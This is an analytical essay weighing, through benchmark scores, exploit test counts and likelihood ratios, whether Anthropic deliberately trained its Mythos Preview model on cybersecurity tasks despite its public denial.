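Mythos Preview's cyber lead is 2 months larger than its general lead, but this difference is smaller than its standard error. The 90% interval for the cyber lead implies a standard error of about 3.04 months. If Mythos Preview's general score was as uncertain as the one Anthropic later published for Mythos 5.1, its general lead has a standard error of about 2.4 months. The standard error of the difference is then √(3.04² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.9 months.

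The two trends also have different baselines, because the Cyber-ECI compares models from several companies while Anthropic's trend includes only Claude models. Claude models had been behind OpenAI's in general ability, so part of Mythos Preview's 5-month lead over the Claude trend was catching up. Its general lead over the industry trend was smaller. If that lead was only 1 month, its cyber lead would exceed its general lead by 6 months instead of 2.

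GPT-5.5's position is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It came within a few months of Mythos Preview, which makes a secret training programme at Anthropic seem less necessary to explain the scores, since cyber ability may have been rising wherever coding improved. But OpenAI had said publicly that it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find vulnerabilities. If GPT-5.5 had similar training, it doesn't show how well a model would score without it, and one could equally ask how Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 without such training.

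The 4-month gap between the two models is uncertain, with a standard error of about 3.3 months if the errors are independent. Because the models share many benchmarks, some of the error probably cancels, making Epoch AI's ranking more reliable than this calculation suggests. The ranking is still weak evidence about what caused the difference.

### What later models add

Anthropic's next releases help show how much cyber ability comes with general ability. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May and judged that it did not surpass Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 followed in June, and Anthropic describes it as far ahead of Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%.

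Opus 5 is the most useful comparison, because Anthropic says it intentionally avoided cyber tasks in training it, and because it was level with Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index. The Firefox test gives these results for full exploits:

| | Successes in 250 trials | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 22 | −2.34 |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 0.10 |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 2.03 |

If Anthropic's account of Opus 5 is right, a model can close a little over half the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 without targeted cybersecurity training. That makes Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview more plausible than it was in April, when no one had seen a model do this.

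The other half is still unexplained. Mythos 5 may have had security training, or a larger model may be better at exploitation than its general score suggests. Anthropic may also have removed security material that would normally be part of Opus 5's coding data, which would make Opus 5 weaker at hacking than a model whose developer ignored the subject. Opus 5 could also have learned some of its skill from the outputs of a Mythos model.

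Anthropic's launch statement about Opus 5 is also firmer than its wording about Mythos Preview. The Opus 5 statement describes a decision about training, whereas calling Mythos Preview's skill a "downstream consequence" is a judgement about what caused it.

### Combining the evidence

Multiplying likelihood ratios can combine the evidence, although the numbers have to be partly invented. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis that Anthropic deliberately trained Mythos Preview on a substantial number of security tasks, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

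Take the cyber excess first. Suppose that targeted training would add 4 months to the cyber lead, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.9 months. The likelihood ratio then depends on the baseline and on how much of the excess came from coding through transfer:

| | No extra transfer from coding | Transfer adds 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| General lead of 5 months (Claude's own trend) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
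| General lead of 1 month (industry trend) | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The same published scores can therefore be modest evidence for targeted training or weak evidence against it. Experiments on transfer between coding and security have produced results ranging from a loss to a clear gain, so they don't show which column is right.

The other ratios are rougher judgements:

- Large gains in maths and long inputs are slightly more likely if the improvement was general: 0.8.
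- The gap between the checkpoints is slightly more likely with targeted training: 1.3.
- Anthropic would probably make its denial if it were true, with a probability of perhaps 80%. If it had trained the model for security, it might still make the denial 20% of the time, by relying on loose wording or by misleading people. The ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

The model's size gets no separate ratio because the general lead already includes its effect. The closeness of GPT-5.5's scores gets a ratio of 1 because nobody knows whether GPT-5.5 was trained for security.

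| | Most favourable to targeted training | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber excess | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Gains in other domains | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Checkpoint gap | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Combined, scores only | 3.0 | 0.62 |
| Probability from even odds, scores only | 75% | 38% |
| Anthropic's denial | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Combined, with the denial | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Probability from even odds, with the denial | 43% | 13% |

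Anthropic's denial matters more than any of the scores. Someone who thinks the company would have issued it whether or not it was true should ignore it and use the scores alone. Someone who gives weight to how easy the training would have been might start from odds of 3 to 1 that it happened, and would end at a probability of about 69% or 32% with the denial included.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each item adds new information. ExploitGym, ExploitBench and SCONE-bench are already part of the Cyber-ECI, and a single cause, such as greater persistence on long tasks, could have raised all three scores. Counting each of them again, with a ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by 8 and raise the 43% to 86%.

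Anthropic's statements depend on each other in the same way. The Opus 5 results seem to support its explanation of Mythos Preview, and might justify a ratio of 0.6, but only if Anthropic is telling the truth about Opus 5. A reader who doubts what Anthropic says about one model has reason to doubt what it says about the other, so the second statement should change their view much less than the first.

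The probability is higher if the hypothesis is only that the training data contained many security exercises, whatever the reason for including them. Anthropic could have written "downstream consequence" in good faith even if that were true, so its denial might have a likelihood ratio of 0.6 instead of 0.25. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability rises from 43% to 64% in the favourable case and from 13% to 27% in the unfavourable one.
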